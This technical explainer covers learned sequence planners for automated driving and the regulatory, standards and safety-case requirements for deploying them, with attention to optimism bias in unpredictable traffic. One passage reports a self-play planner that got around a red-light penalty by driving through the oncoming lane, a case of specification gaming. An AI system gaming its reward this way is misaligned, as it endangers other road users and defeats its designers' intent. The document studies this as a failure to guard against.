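# Deploying learned driving planners on real vehicles: safety requirements in unpredictable traffic

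## What a learned sequence planner is and what it does in a car

A learned sequence planner is a neural network that chooses a car's next actions by predicting how a whole stretch of driving will go. Engineers train it on recordings of what the car could observe, what it did, and how things turned out. In a car, it is one part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task without a human driver. Such systems are already in commercial service, and the robotaxi operator Waymo had passed 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving when it published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

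The planner controls one car, which engineers call the ego vehicle. Other road users act independently, so traffic is stochastic, meaning that the same action in the same visible situation can end safely or in a crash. This is a problem for any planner that learns from results, because a good result in the recordings may be due more to another driver's patience than to the ego vehicle's actions.

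### One planning cycle

An ADS repeats a loop, typically about ten times a second. On Waymo's cars, lidar measures the shape of the surroundings with laser pulses, cameras capture signs and signal colours, and radar tracks speeds and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, each with a position, size and velocity, and locates the ego vehicle on a map. Prediction software estimates where each object may go over the next few seconds. The planner then picks a trajectory for the ego vehicle, which is a series of positions with a time for each, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The loop restarts with new sensor data after the car has driven only a small part of the trajectory.

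NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports unusually complete figures for one research planner. The planner outputs 64 future positions at ten per second, which covers 6.4 seconds of driving. One full pass takes 99 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card, just under the 100-millisecond limit that NVIDIA describes as typical. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. Processing the camera images takes about 20 milliseconds, generating a short written explanation of what the car should do takes 70, and generating the trajectory takes 9.

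Many current systems merge the stages. An end-to-end network maps camera images to a trajectory or directly to steering. It must still perform perception and prediction internally, but it may not produce a list of objects that an engineer can inspect.

### Learning from recordings

The vocabulary for what follows comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards. The state is the situation at one moment, as far as the planner can know it. An action is what it does next. A reward is a number that scores the step, and the return is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the stretch:

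$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple driving example. The state is six numbers: the ego vehicle's speed, its heading error, its distance from the lane centre, the distance to the car in front, that car's speed, and the distance to the next red light. The action is a steering command and a target speed. The reward rises with speed, drops slightly when the car strays from its lane, and drops a great deal for a crash or a traffic violation. Somebody has to write that reward by hand, and in doing so chooses how much crash risk to accept in exchange for progress.

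Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a planner training on public roads would learn to avoid crashes partly by crashing. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses a fixed set of recordings, and the planner tries nothing out before it goes into use. For one test, Villaflor and colleagues used about 17 hours of driving by simulated autopilots, recorded as roughly 300,000 steps at five per second. The known weakness of this approach is distribution shift, described in *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022). The planner makes a mistake in a situation the recordings do not cover, and that mistake takes it further from the situations it learned from.

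### The Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer

Two papers from 2021 started the work on learned sequence planners. Both use a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) rewrote each recording as a repeating sequence of the return still to come, the state and the action. Because the recorded episode is over, the return at each step can be calculated by adding up the rewards that followed. They then trained the network to predict each action from the last few triples. The network learns roughly what a driver did next in recordings that looked like the current one and went on to collect the same return.

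While the car is driving, the future return is unknown, so the engineer specifies a desired value, called the target return. The network takes this target and the current state and outputs an action. The car executes the action, the software subtracts the reward just received from the target, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the reward is one point per metre and the engineer asks for 80 points over ten seconds, an average of 29 km/h. A delivery van then blocks the lane, and after four seconds the car has covered only five metres. Earning the remaining 75 points in six seconds would take an average of 45 km/h, so the delay has raised the speed the planner is asked to reach. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), which applies the Decision Transformer to traffic lights for emergency vehicles, acknowledges a related problem: the running target can drift outside the range the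 network saw in training. This happened in under 2% of episodes, even at extreme targets, but the paper warns that it may be more common on larger or irregular road networks.

According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), the target return usually starts above the theoretical maximum, to push the network towards its best behaviour. This is mostly harmless in a game or a simulated walking robot, where actions largely determine the result. In traffic it produces optimism bias, where the planner chooses actions as if the parts of the outcome it can't control will turn out well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a high target favours actions with a high upper tail of returns over actions with a high average return. The same survey reports that a small, plain network given a target return matches the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of locomotion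 tasks. The target therefore seems to matter much more than the transformer, so anyone judging a planner should ask whether it takes a desired result as an input, whatever its architecture.

The Trajectory Transformer, described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021), is a network trained to predict the states, actions and rewards in a recording, one number at a time. It chooses actions without a target, using beam search, a method from machine translation. Starting from the present moment, the model generates many possible continuations step by step. After each step, the search keeps the handful with the highest sum of reward so far and estimated reward to come. When the search reaches the end of the horizon, the car executes the first action of the best sequence and the search starts again.

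The sequences the model generates include the other cars' movements, so a search that keeps the best sequences also keeps those in which the oncoming driver happened to brake. This optimism bias comes from generating states and actions together, which Janner and colleagues point out also keeps the search from choosing actions that no recording contains.

It is also slow. With the six-number state above, each time step takes ten numbers (six for the state, two for the action, one for the reward and one for the estimate of reward to come). A six-second candidate at ten steps a second therefore takes 600 numbers, which the model must generate one at a time. Janner and colleagues report that choosing an action can take up to several seconds when the model uses a long history, which they say rules out real-time control for most systems.

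### Planners of 2025 and 2026

None of the companies discussed below describes its planner as either of these two. Current research has moved to other designs, only some of which are conditioned on a good outcome.

The simplest learned planners copy human drivers. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) presents an imitation planner with 68 million parameters that uses only camera input and trains in under a day on one eight-GPU machine, yet outperforms two versions of NVIDIA's much larger Alpamayo in NVIDIA's own simulator. Pure imitation uses no target return and no search. Its weaknesses include the copycat problem, in which the network learns to keep doing whatever the car was just doing, because in recordings that is nearly always right.

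Imitation is also difficult when drivers respond differently to the same situation. If half of them pass a parked van and half wait behind it, averaging their behaviour produces a bad plan. Diffusion planners avoid this by starting from random noise and refining it, in a few steps, into one complete trajectory, so one run may pass the van and another may wait. By default such a planner imitates, but if an engineer steers the refinement towards trajectories that score well, it is again optimizing for outcomes.

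Vision-language-action models add a language model that has learned about the world from text and images. In one such model, *Alpamayo-R1*, the network processes the camera images and writes a sentence or two on what the car should do and why, and a diffusion-type decoder then generates the trajectory. NVIDIA trained the model on 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries and then refined it with reinforcement learning. When NVIDIA added a reward for safe trajectories to the reinforcement learning, the rate of close encounters fell from 6.2% to 3.7%. While driving, the model neither receives a target return nor compares predicted futures. *Alpamayo-R1* lists that kind of forward simulation as future work.

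Planners that use a world model compare possible futures before choosing a trajectory. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next if the ego vehicle takes a given action, and the planner uses it to test candidate trajectories. Of current planners, these are the most similar to the Trajectory Transformer, and they are just as vulnerable to the model's errors. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, 2026) made the predictions about a hundred times faster by compressing the images. It can now run 256 candidates eight frames ahead in 0.8 seconds, which is still eight times the time NVIDIA allows for a whole cycle. Given a goal 20 metres ahead, the chosen trajectories ended on average 4 metres from it, or 2.8 metres with 8,192 candidates. The system received that goal as a camera view of the true future, which no car on the road will have. The categories are also starting to blend,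 and *DriveWorld-VLA* (2026) combines a world model and a vision-language-action model in one network.

In self-play, a planner trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so the surrounding traffic becomes more competent as the planner does (*TerraZero*, 2026). Self-play uses no recordings of human driving, so it only loosely fits the definition of a learned sequence planner, but it raises much the same safety questions. Gigaflow, the best-known self-play system for driving, covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days, according to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026).

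Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, are trying to bring the method to a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on the city's own map, with 32 agents at a time in a 200-metre square, and one of their models trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving. The simulator penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction, so in some cases the planner drove around it through the oncoming lane.

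A more serious concern is that self-play trains a planner among copies of itself, which are easier to drive with than other road users. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main challenges for self-play on real roads. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that more training alone did not close the gap between driving among copies and driving among cars that follow a simple rule. It attributes much of the reduction in this gap to Gigaflow's varied rewards. A little human data may also help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), planners trained on 100 maps caused collisions with rule-following traffic in 28.9% of runs. Adding half an hour of human driving data cut that to 16.8%, while three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on 50,000 maps without human data gave 3.8%. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage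 for self-play over training a single learning car among recorded and rule-following ones.

Sisask and colleagues, like the Gigaflow team, also feed the planner a set of coefficients that determine how heavily it weighs collisions, red lights or discomfort. These resemble a target return, but they set the planner's priorities, whereas a target return specifies the result, including the part that other people decide.

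### What companies disclose

Companies publish much less than researchers. The fullest account is Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component of its large model fuses the camera, lidar and radar data, a second interprets unusual scenes with a vision-language model, and a decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectory. Waymo then trains a smaller copy to run in the car and improves it by reinforcement learning in simulation. A separate layer checks the trajectories. Waymo's 2026 post adds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control, so they provide hints while a faster processing path handles the driving. Neither post gives an update rate, a planning horizon or the rule for choosing between trajectories, which would show whether the planner searches for good outcomes.

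NVIDIA runs Alpamayo in the end-to-end half of its commercial driving software and pairs it with a safety-certified perception and planning stack. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA similarly uses an end-to-end network for the core driving alongside a classical safety stack.

Less is documented about Tesla's planner. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*, describes an end-to-end network that learns from video of human driving. According to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of unsigned notes on a 2025 talk by Tesla's head of AI, the network takes in video from seven cameras at 36 frames a second, with 30 seconds of history, and outputs the next steering and acceleration. If the notes are accurate, that output is a command for the present instant, which would give a separate checker less to examine than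 a six-second trajectory does. Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, Apollo Go, has mostly described its simulator, Apollo World. Apollo World is also a world model, but it generates up to 100,000 km of practice driving a day, whereas a planner would consult a world model on the road.

### Where the randomness comes from

Much of what seems random in traffic depends on things the ego vehicle cannot observe, such as whether a driver waiting to turn across its path intends to go now or wait. Villaflor and colleagues observe that the same turning manoeuvre can take the ego vehicle safely through an intersection or into a crash, depending on other drivers' intentions. Past observations help a little, since a car that has been slowing for two seconds is more likely to turn than one that has not. This is a fair argument for planners that use sequences of observations instead of single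 snapshots.

Some road users are hidden from the ego vehicle's sensors, such as a child behind a parked van or a car about to come round a corner. The vehicle can get a better view by slowing down or edging forward.

Traffic lights also change, and a camera image doesn't show how long a green light will stay green. Sisask and colleagues train for this by switching each light at random intervals of half a second to ten seconds, which is much more erratic than a real junction.

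Some road users also break the rules. Waymo (2026) introduced its world model with a simulation, based on a real event, of its car evading a vehicle travelling in the wrong direction. Such events are rare enough that a training set of ordinary recordings may contain none.

### From the simulator to the car

Nearly all the results above come from simulators, which are easier to drive in than real roads in several ways. Villaflor and colleagues took the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from the simulator because commercial projects already have systems to supply them. On a real car, those systems sometimes miss an object or place it half a metre from where it is. Sisask and colleagues made their training somewhat more realistic by withholding the distinction between pedestrians and vehicles, which their car's perception software does not make.

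A simulator can also pause while the planner computes, so the Trajectory Transformer's slow search does no harm there. A car at 50 km/h, however, travels 28 metres while it waits two seconds for a decision.

Tyres and brakes set limits that a simple simulator may leave out. In the first Tartu experiments, the agents took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage. Sisask and colleagues then capped the available grip at a value drawn separately for each vehicle and added random errors of up to 10% in steering and acceleration, all hidden from the planner. Planners trained without the steering and acceleration errors made no meaningful progress when moved to a second simulator with more realistic vehicle behaviour. The friction coefficients run from 0.7 to 1.3, which covers only dry road. Tartu has snowy winters, and the coefficient on packed snow is nearer 0.25, which increases the braking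 distance from 50 km/h to about 39 metres, compared with about 14 metres at 0.7.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how much these gaps matter in total. Waabi, which develops self-driving software, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7%, but Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) notes that the score comes from Waabi's own testing method and that other companies do not share similar measurements.

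Researchers can also restart a simulator. In the Tartu training, an episode lasts at most 40 seconds, and the next one begins with newly placed traffic. A collision with another vehicle ends an agent's run early only if that agent drew a collision penalty in the upper half of the range. Other agents keep driving after a collision. The researchers can return to the same moment, change one action and see what would have happened. A car on the road goes through each situation only once, and if it ends well, the recording does not show how close it came to ending badly.

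## Deciding how safe the vehicle must be and what must be shown

Before anyone can judge a planner, someone has to write down where the car will drive, how much risk is acceptable there, and what evidence would show whether the planner stays within that limit. It is best to do this before the first test results arrive, because a team that already has a planner can easily choose the roads and scores on which that planner does well.

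### The operational design domain

The safety requirement starts with the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers design an ADS. A crash rate means little without a specified ODD, because an hour of driving on an empty industrial estate carries very different risks from an hour in a city centre when children are leaving school.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles in the EU. The manufacturer sets the operational design domain (ODD), but the car must detect the ODD's limits while driving and anticipate leaving it. The limits include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road type and, where relevant, geographical area. When the car reaches a limit, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a standstill in the safest place available,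 normally without braking harder than 4 m/s².

The ODD of a small robotaxi service might cover the mapped streets of one district with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, on dry or wet roads, but not in snow or ice. An ODD for the Tartu planner would need to exclude snow and ice because the planner was never trained on slippery roads.

A condition can serve as a limit in the ODD only if the car can detect in time that it no longer holds. Other people's good behaviour, such as oncoming drivers slowing down for a turning vehicle, does not meet this requirement, because by the time a driver has failed to brake, the car may be halfway across the junction. A service can instead exclude the manoeuvre from its ODD and route its cars around unprotected turns, where they would cross oncoming traffic with no signal to stop it. It then loses some journeys, but its planner no longer faces one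 of the situations in which optimism bias does most harm.

### Acceptance criteria

Most rules start from the absence of unreasonable risk, which can't be tested without a comparison. Under the EU regulation, risk is unreasonable if the overall danger to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. This definition does not specify how good the human driver is.

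"Better than the average driver" is the easiest standard to support with statistics, because crash records describe the average. It is also a low standard, because the records include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. In the United States, about three in ten road deaths involve a drunk driver. A car that only matches the average is therefore more dangerous than a sober, attentive driver.

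An average can also hide a higher crash rate in some situations. Suppose human drivers in a district have 100 serious crashes over a given distance, ten of them at unprotected turns. A planner that has 80 over the same distance looks a fifth safer, even if 30 of them happen at those turns. Optimism bias could well produce this pattern. A planner should have fewer rear-end collisions because it is never distracted, but it will have more crashes at turns if it is too quick to assume that oncoming drivers will yield.

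The UN rules adopted in June 2026 set a higher standard. They require an ADS to pose no unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful person, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This standard excludes drunk and distracted drivers from the comparison, but meeting it is hard to measure because no crash database separates careful drivers from the rest.

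Proposed guidance on the UN rules, summarised in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, uses the competent and careful driver as a general, technology-neutral benchmark. Manufacturers have to explain how they determine and apply this benchmark, taking national differences into account. They may use a reference driver, a set of required behaviours, or both, and the guidance treats neither as better. If they use data on a driver population, they must select and interpret it appropriately.

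The choice of criterion matters a good deal for a learned planner. A reference-driver test typically puts a model of an alert human into an emerging conflict and checks whether the ADS does at least as well from that point. If the planner has pulled out in front of an oncoming car, an alert human taking over at that moment might crash too, so the planner could pass the test despite having created the conflict. A behavioural criterion applies earlier, when the planner decides whether the gap is long enough. Anyone worried about optimism bias should therefore insist on behavioural criteria, whatever else the manufacturer uses.

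The EU regulation's often-quoted figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation appears only in a footnote, as an indicative value that manufacturers "could" consider for market introduction. The European Commission based it on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

The figure amounts to one death in ten million hours, or one in 300 million kilometres at an average of 30 km/h. Engineers can divide it among components, but it leaves out injuries, and testing it directly requires driving an enormous distance. Measuring risk per hour also favours slow cars. A planner that hesitates at junctions and takes 40 minutes over a 20-minute journey halves its fatality rate per hour if the risk per journey stays the same.

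A car that never turns at a junction will pass every collision test there, so over-caution needs its own limit. The EU regulation requires the ADS to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic, and the UN text has a provision on unreasonable disruption. A British proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that normal interaction doesn't count as disruption. The car could join from a slip road, slow for a traffic light or wait at an unprotected turn, even though others must adapt their speed. Neither provision includes a numerical limit, so a team has to set one, such as the longest acceptable wait when safe gaps are available.

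A workable requirement combines three criteria. A maximum fatality rate limits the total risk, the planner must perform each important manoeuvre as a careful driver would, and a limit on needless waiting stops it from meeting the other two criteria by standing still.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is a UN body in which several dozen governments agree on common rules for vehicles. In June 2026 it adopted two texts on automated driving, and its members intended the technical requirements in both to be the same. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle type before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a separate agreement whose members include the United States and China.

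The performance requirements are qualitative. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes several from the January 2026 draft, including "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The system must also detect and respond to anything relevant to its driving, and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid.

These duties apply in nominal, critical and failure situations. The EU regulation uses the same three categories and defines them. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable, non-critical interactions with other traffic. Critical scenarios involve unexpected and exceptionally unlikely conditions, or system weaknesses exposed by heavy rain, glare or miscommunication. In failure scenarios, part of the ADS or the vehicle breaks down.

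Oncoming drivers who refuse to slow down are common in most cities, so they should be classed as nominal scenarios, which the planner should handle without emergency braking. A team that classes them as critical scenarios, as rare events, bases its requirement on the same optimistic assumption as the planner, that oncoming drivers will slow down.

Most of the remaining obligations fall on the manufacturer. It must run a safety management system covering development, production, use on the road and the period after release, with periodic internal and independent audits. It must also provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, and show that each test environment is credible. For a simulator, that means understanding its limitations well enough to know which results to rely on.

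The manufacturer then assembles a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the fleet, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle carries a data recorder for automated driving.

A co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts rely more on these management, safety-case and monitoring duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). This approach has some merit for learned planners, because developers can train a network to pass any fixed list of tests. But it also lets manufacturers propose their own thresholds, and one authority may accept an argument that another would reject.

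The drafting is also unfinished. A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. In October, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one model handles everything from perception to decisions. It said that it is hard to see how such a model decides and to reproduce its behaviour, and that investigators would have trouble finding the cause of an accident. Japan suggested that regulators first identify the issues and then consider whether these systems need their own requirements. The agenda for the working group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes end-to-end systems and the assessment of competent and careful driving.

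As of December 2026, Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported a wait of roughly one month, which does not fit that procedure.

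Eleven countries and the EU voted on 24 June to place GTR 26 in the registry of the 1998 agreement, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GTR 26 binds no manufacturer until a government puts it into national law. Each party should now start that process and must explain in writing if it finds it cannot adopt the text, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety.

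The accompanying guidance is at an earlier stage. The drafters submitted a version dated 13 November to the World Forum's session later that month (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The guidance covers what evidence to provide and how to structure a safety case.

### Approval in the EU, Britain and the United States

EU authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. The 2022 regulation covers driverless vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in automated valet parking. A limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type has kept these services small. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible only for valet parking at up to 30 km/h, and did not change the 10⁻⁷ footnote.

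The EU rules are more useful than the UN texts for writing requirements, because they give numbers for particular manoeuvres. For example, a car travelling below 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian was hidden, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

The provision on turning across oncoming traffic sets a limit on optimism. Traffic with priority should not have to slow down at all. Where traffic density justifies a tighter gap, the planner may count on the oncoming driver to react within 1.5 seconds and to brake at no more than 3 m/s², on a dry road in good condition. A driver approaching at speed $v$, with reaction time $\rho$ and deceleration $\beta$, can stop before the point where the paths cross if the time to collision is at least

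$$T = \rho + \frac{v}{2\beta}$$

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, this comes to 3.8 seconds. A planner trained on recordings full of drivers who braked hard and avoided a crash might learn to accept 2.5 seconds. After reacting, the oncoming driver would then have about 14 metres left to stop, which requires braking at about 7 m/s², close to the limit on dry asphalt. The planner would break the requirement even though every such turn in the recordings was successful.

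Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the comparison with human drivers into primary legislation. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for British roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, which the Act defines as driving to an acceptably safe standard with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Act does not specify a crash rate. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. In 2025, the government was aiming to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

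The United States does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers themselves certify that it meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards. For example, Tesla began offering rides in its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The next day NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car complies with federal rules, because it lacks the steering wheel, mirrors and brake pedal they typically require, according to *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026), an Associated Press report published by NOTUS.

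These questions are about equipment, and no federal standard governs how an ADS must drive. A Cybercab could therefore satisfy every one of them with a planner that regularly takes risky guesses about what oncoming drivers will do. Sidley explains that US law requires federal standards to be specific and objective, which makes it hard to include a safety case in them, and considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy GTR 26 into its regulations. States fill part of the gap, and California's permits are the best-known example.

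Federal policy may still change. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and driving competence. The agency is taking comments until at least July 2027.

### What the engineering standards ask of a learned component

The EU regulation distinguishes functional safety, which concerns malfunctions such as a processor fault, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without a fault because the design is not good enough for the situation. Optimism bias is an operational safety problem, because the car pulls out unsafely even though the computer is running the network exactly as its engineers intended.

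ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and at level D the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For software, the standard calls for traceable requirements, reviews and thorough tests of the code, but sets no target failure rate.

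For a learned planner, this covers the computer, the program that runs the network, and the connection to steering and brakes, but it addresses little of the driving itself. The same few routines process every scene, so a test can run every line of their code and still miss a bad decision that comes from the learned weights.

ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", covers the operational side. Engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness in the design into a hazard. They reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. For a learned sequence planner, one triggering condition is an oncoming driver who doesn't brake. This exposes a weakness in the training method, which credits the ego vehicle's actions for outcomes that depended on other drivers braking.

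ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both lines of work to AI components. A team translates the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data, analyses the causes of the model's errors and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The data requirements matter most here. A team should be able to say how many recordings contain a driver who did not give way, and how those encounters ended. Eighty thousand hours of driving with almost no crashes would not be enough to establish this, because adding more data of the same kind does not reduce survivorship bias.

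UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless product must contain. It lists many topics to address, including machine learning, and requires an independent assessment. It also calls for measurements during operation that would reveal false assumptions. It does not prescribe a road test or an acceptable crash rate.

A newer document, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation*, gives guidance for the ADS as a whole. It covers both systems that may ask a person to take over and systems that don't need anyone to take over within their ODD. It exempts any ADS that was already in operation or under development when the document came out.

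A company can follow all of these standards and still have to decide for itself how short a gap its planner may accept.

### Dividing the risk among components

Suppose a company adopts the EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour for the whole vehicle. Perception, the brakes, the computers, the map and everything else need a share, so the planner gets a tenth, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. It decides ten times a second, which is 36,000 times an hour:

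$$\frac{10^{-8}}{36{,}000} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-13}$$

The planner is therefore allowed about one fatal decision in 3.6 trillion. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, a tester would need about 11 trillion independent decisions with no fatal ones. One car making ten decisions a second would take more than 30,000 years to reach that number.

More computing power would not fix the test. Decisions a tenth of a second apart concern nearly the same scene, so they are far from independent. A tester also usually cannot tell whether a single decision was fatal, because the next decision may correct the error and the result also depends on what other people do in the meantime.

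It is more useful to allocate the risk to whole manoeuvres. Say the car makes four unprotected turns an hour and the company gives them a quarter of the planner's share. That allows about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per turn. For someone to die, the planner must accept a gap that is too short, the run-time check must miss the error, the oncoming driver must fail to avoid the collision, and the collision must be fatal. Assume, for illustration, that the check misses one such error in 100, that one oncoming driver in ten fails to avoid the car, and that one collision in 100 kills somebody. The planner can then accept too short a gap at most about once in 16,000 turns. Around 48,000 representative turns without an error would support that rate, and a simulator, or perhaps a fleet, could complete that many.

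Most of the improvement comes from multiplying the fractions together, so a reviewer should examine those fractions most closely. If the check uses the same list of objects as the planner, both will miss a motorcycle that isn't on the list. In the worst case, the factor of 100 disappears, and the planner must make no more than one error in 1.6 million turns.

The figure for oncoming drivers is even more suspect because it doesn't account for the planner's optimism bias. One driver in ten may fail to avoid the car at the gaps in the recordings, but the share will be higher at the shorter gaps that an optimistic planner chooses. A careful team would assume that no other driver will avoid the car once the gap falls below the EU limit. If the check still catches 99 errors in 100, the permitted error rate would then be one in 160,000 turns.

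### A safety case for a learned planner

The safety case joins these pieces into one argument. It starts from a single claim about a particular vehicle, software version and ODD, and divides it until each part is small enough for evidence to support or refute. For the robotaxi service described above, a short version could look like this:

- The vehicle, with this version of the planner, is free from unreasonable risk in its ODD. This means that it drives at least as safely as a competent and careful driver and causes fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.
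  - It stays within its ODD and stops safely when it can't. Evidence: tests in which snow, fog or a road closure arrives during a journey, and records of where the car stopped.
  - The planner does not depend on cooperation beyond the stated limit. Evidence: the gaps it accepts at unprotected turns, and closed-loop tests with oncoming drivers who keep their speed or accelerate.
  - The predictions it uses are accurate enough for its decisions. Evidence: comparisons of predicted and observed frequencies, kept separate for rare and dangerous outcomes.
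  - The run-time check catches the planner's remaining errors. Evidence: deliberately inserted bad plans, and a count of the cases in which planner and check fail together.
  - The car does not obstruct traffic by waiting needlessly. Evidence: waiting times and refused gaps, compared with those of careful drivers at the same junctions.
  - The total risk is below the limit. Evidence: crash data from the road, and simulated results with proof that the simulator reproduces the behaviour that matters.
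  - The company will notice if any of this stops being true. Evidence: named measurements, the level at which each one triggers action, and an audited process for restricting or withdrawing the service.

An assessor should check whether branches that look separate rest on the same evidence. If the simulated drivers learned from the same recordings as the planner, they will probably be as patient as the drivers in those recordings, and a planner that relies on other drivers' patience will do well among them. The second and sixth branches would then both look sound but be wrong. Evidence from a different source, such as crash reconstructions or roadside video of near misses, helps more here than another million simulated kilometres.

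The top claim should name the software version because retraining can change any of a network's weights. An update that improves roundabouts may also shorten the gaps the planner accepts at a crossroads, and reading the code would not reveal the change. Regulators have not settled how to handle this. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system (also listed by GlobalAutoRegs) under which audits of a company's processes for data, training and changes would remove the need to re-approve each model update. This would save companies and regulators a lot of paperwork. But it would be safe only if those processes make the company repeat the tests behind every branch of the safety argument that the new weights could affect, which for a planner is nearly every branch.

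## Testing a planner for optimism about other road users

The safety case above includes the claim that the planner depends on other drivers' cooperation only up to a stated limit. Counting successful journeys won't test this claim, because most drivers cooperate, and a planner that relies on them too heavily will still usually complete its journey. A better test would be based on how the planner comes to rely on cooperation.

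### Why a high target selects lucky actions

The Decision Transformer learns how likely the recorded drivers were to take action $a$, given the state $s$ and the return $R$ that they went on to collect. Bayes' rule splits this probability into two factors:

$$p(a \mid s, R) = \frac{p(R \mid s, a)\,p(a \mid s)}{p(R \mid s)} \propto p(R \mid s, a)\,p(a \mid s)$$

Here $p(a \mid s)$ is how often drivers took the action in that state, and $p(R \mid s, a)$ is how often the action then led to that return, which depends partly on what other people did next. The denominator is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

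A planner that aims for the best average result would instead choose

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_R R\;p(R \mid s, a)$$

This sum covers every possible return, so a crash that follows an action one time in ten lowers that action's score. The conditional probability depends only on the target return, so when the target is high, a collision counts the same as a slightly slower journey that also misses the target.

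Villaflor and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first leads to a return of 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the second leads to 6 or 4. The second has a higher average return (5 rather than 0) and a better worst case. Suppose the recordings contain both actions equally often, and an engineer sets the target to the highest return in the data, which is 10. The second action never yields 10, so its probability given that target is zero, and the Decision Transformer always chooses the first.

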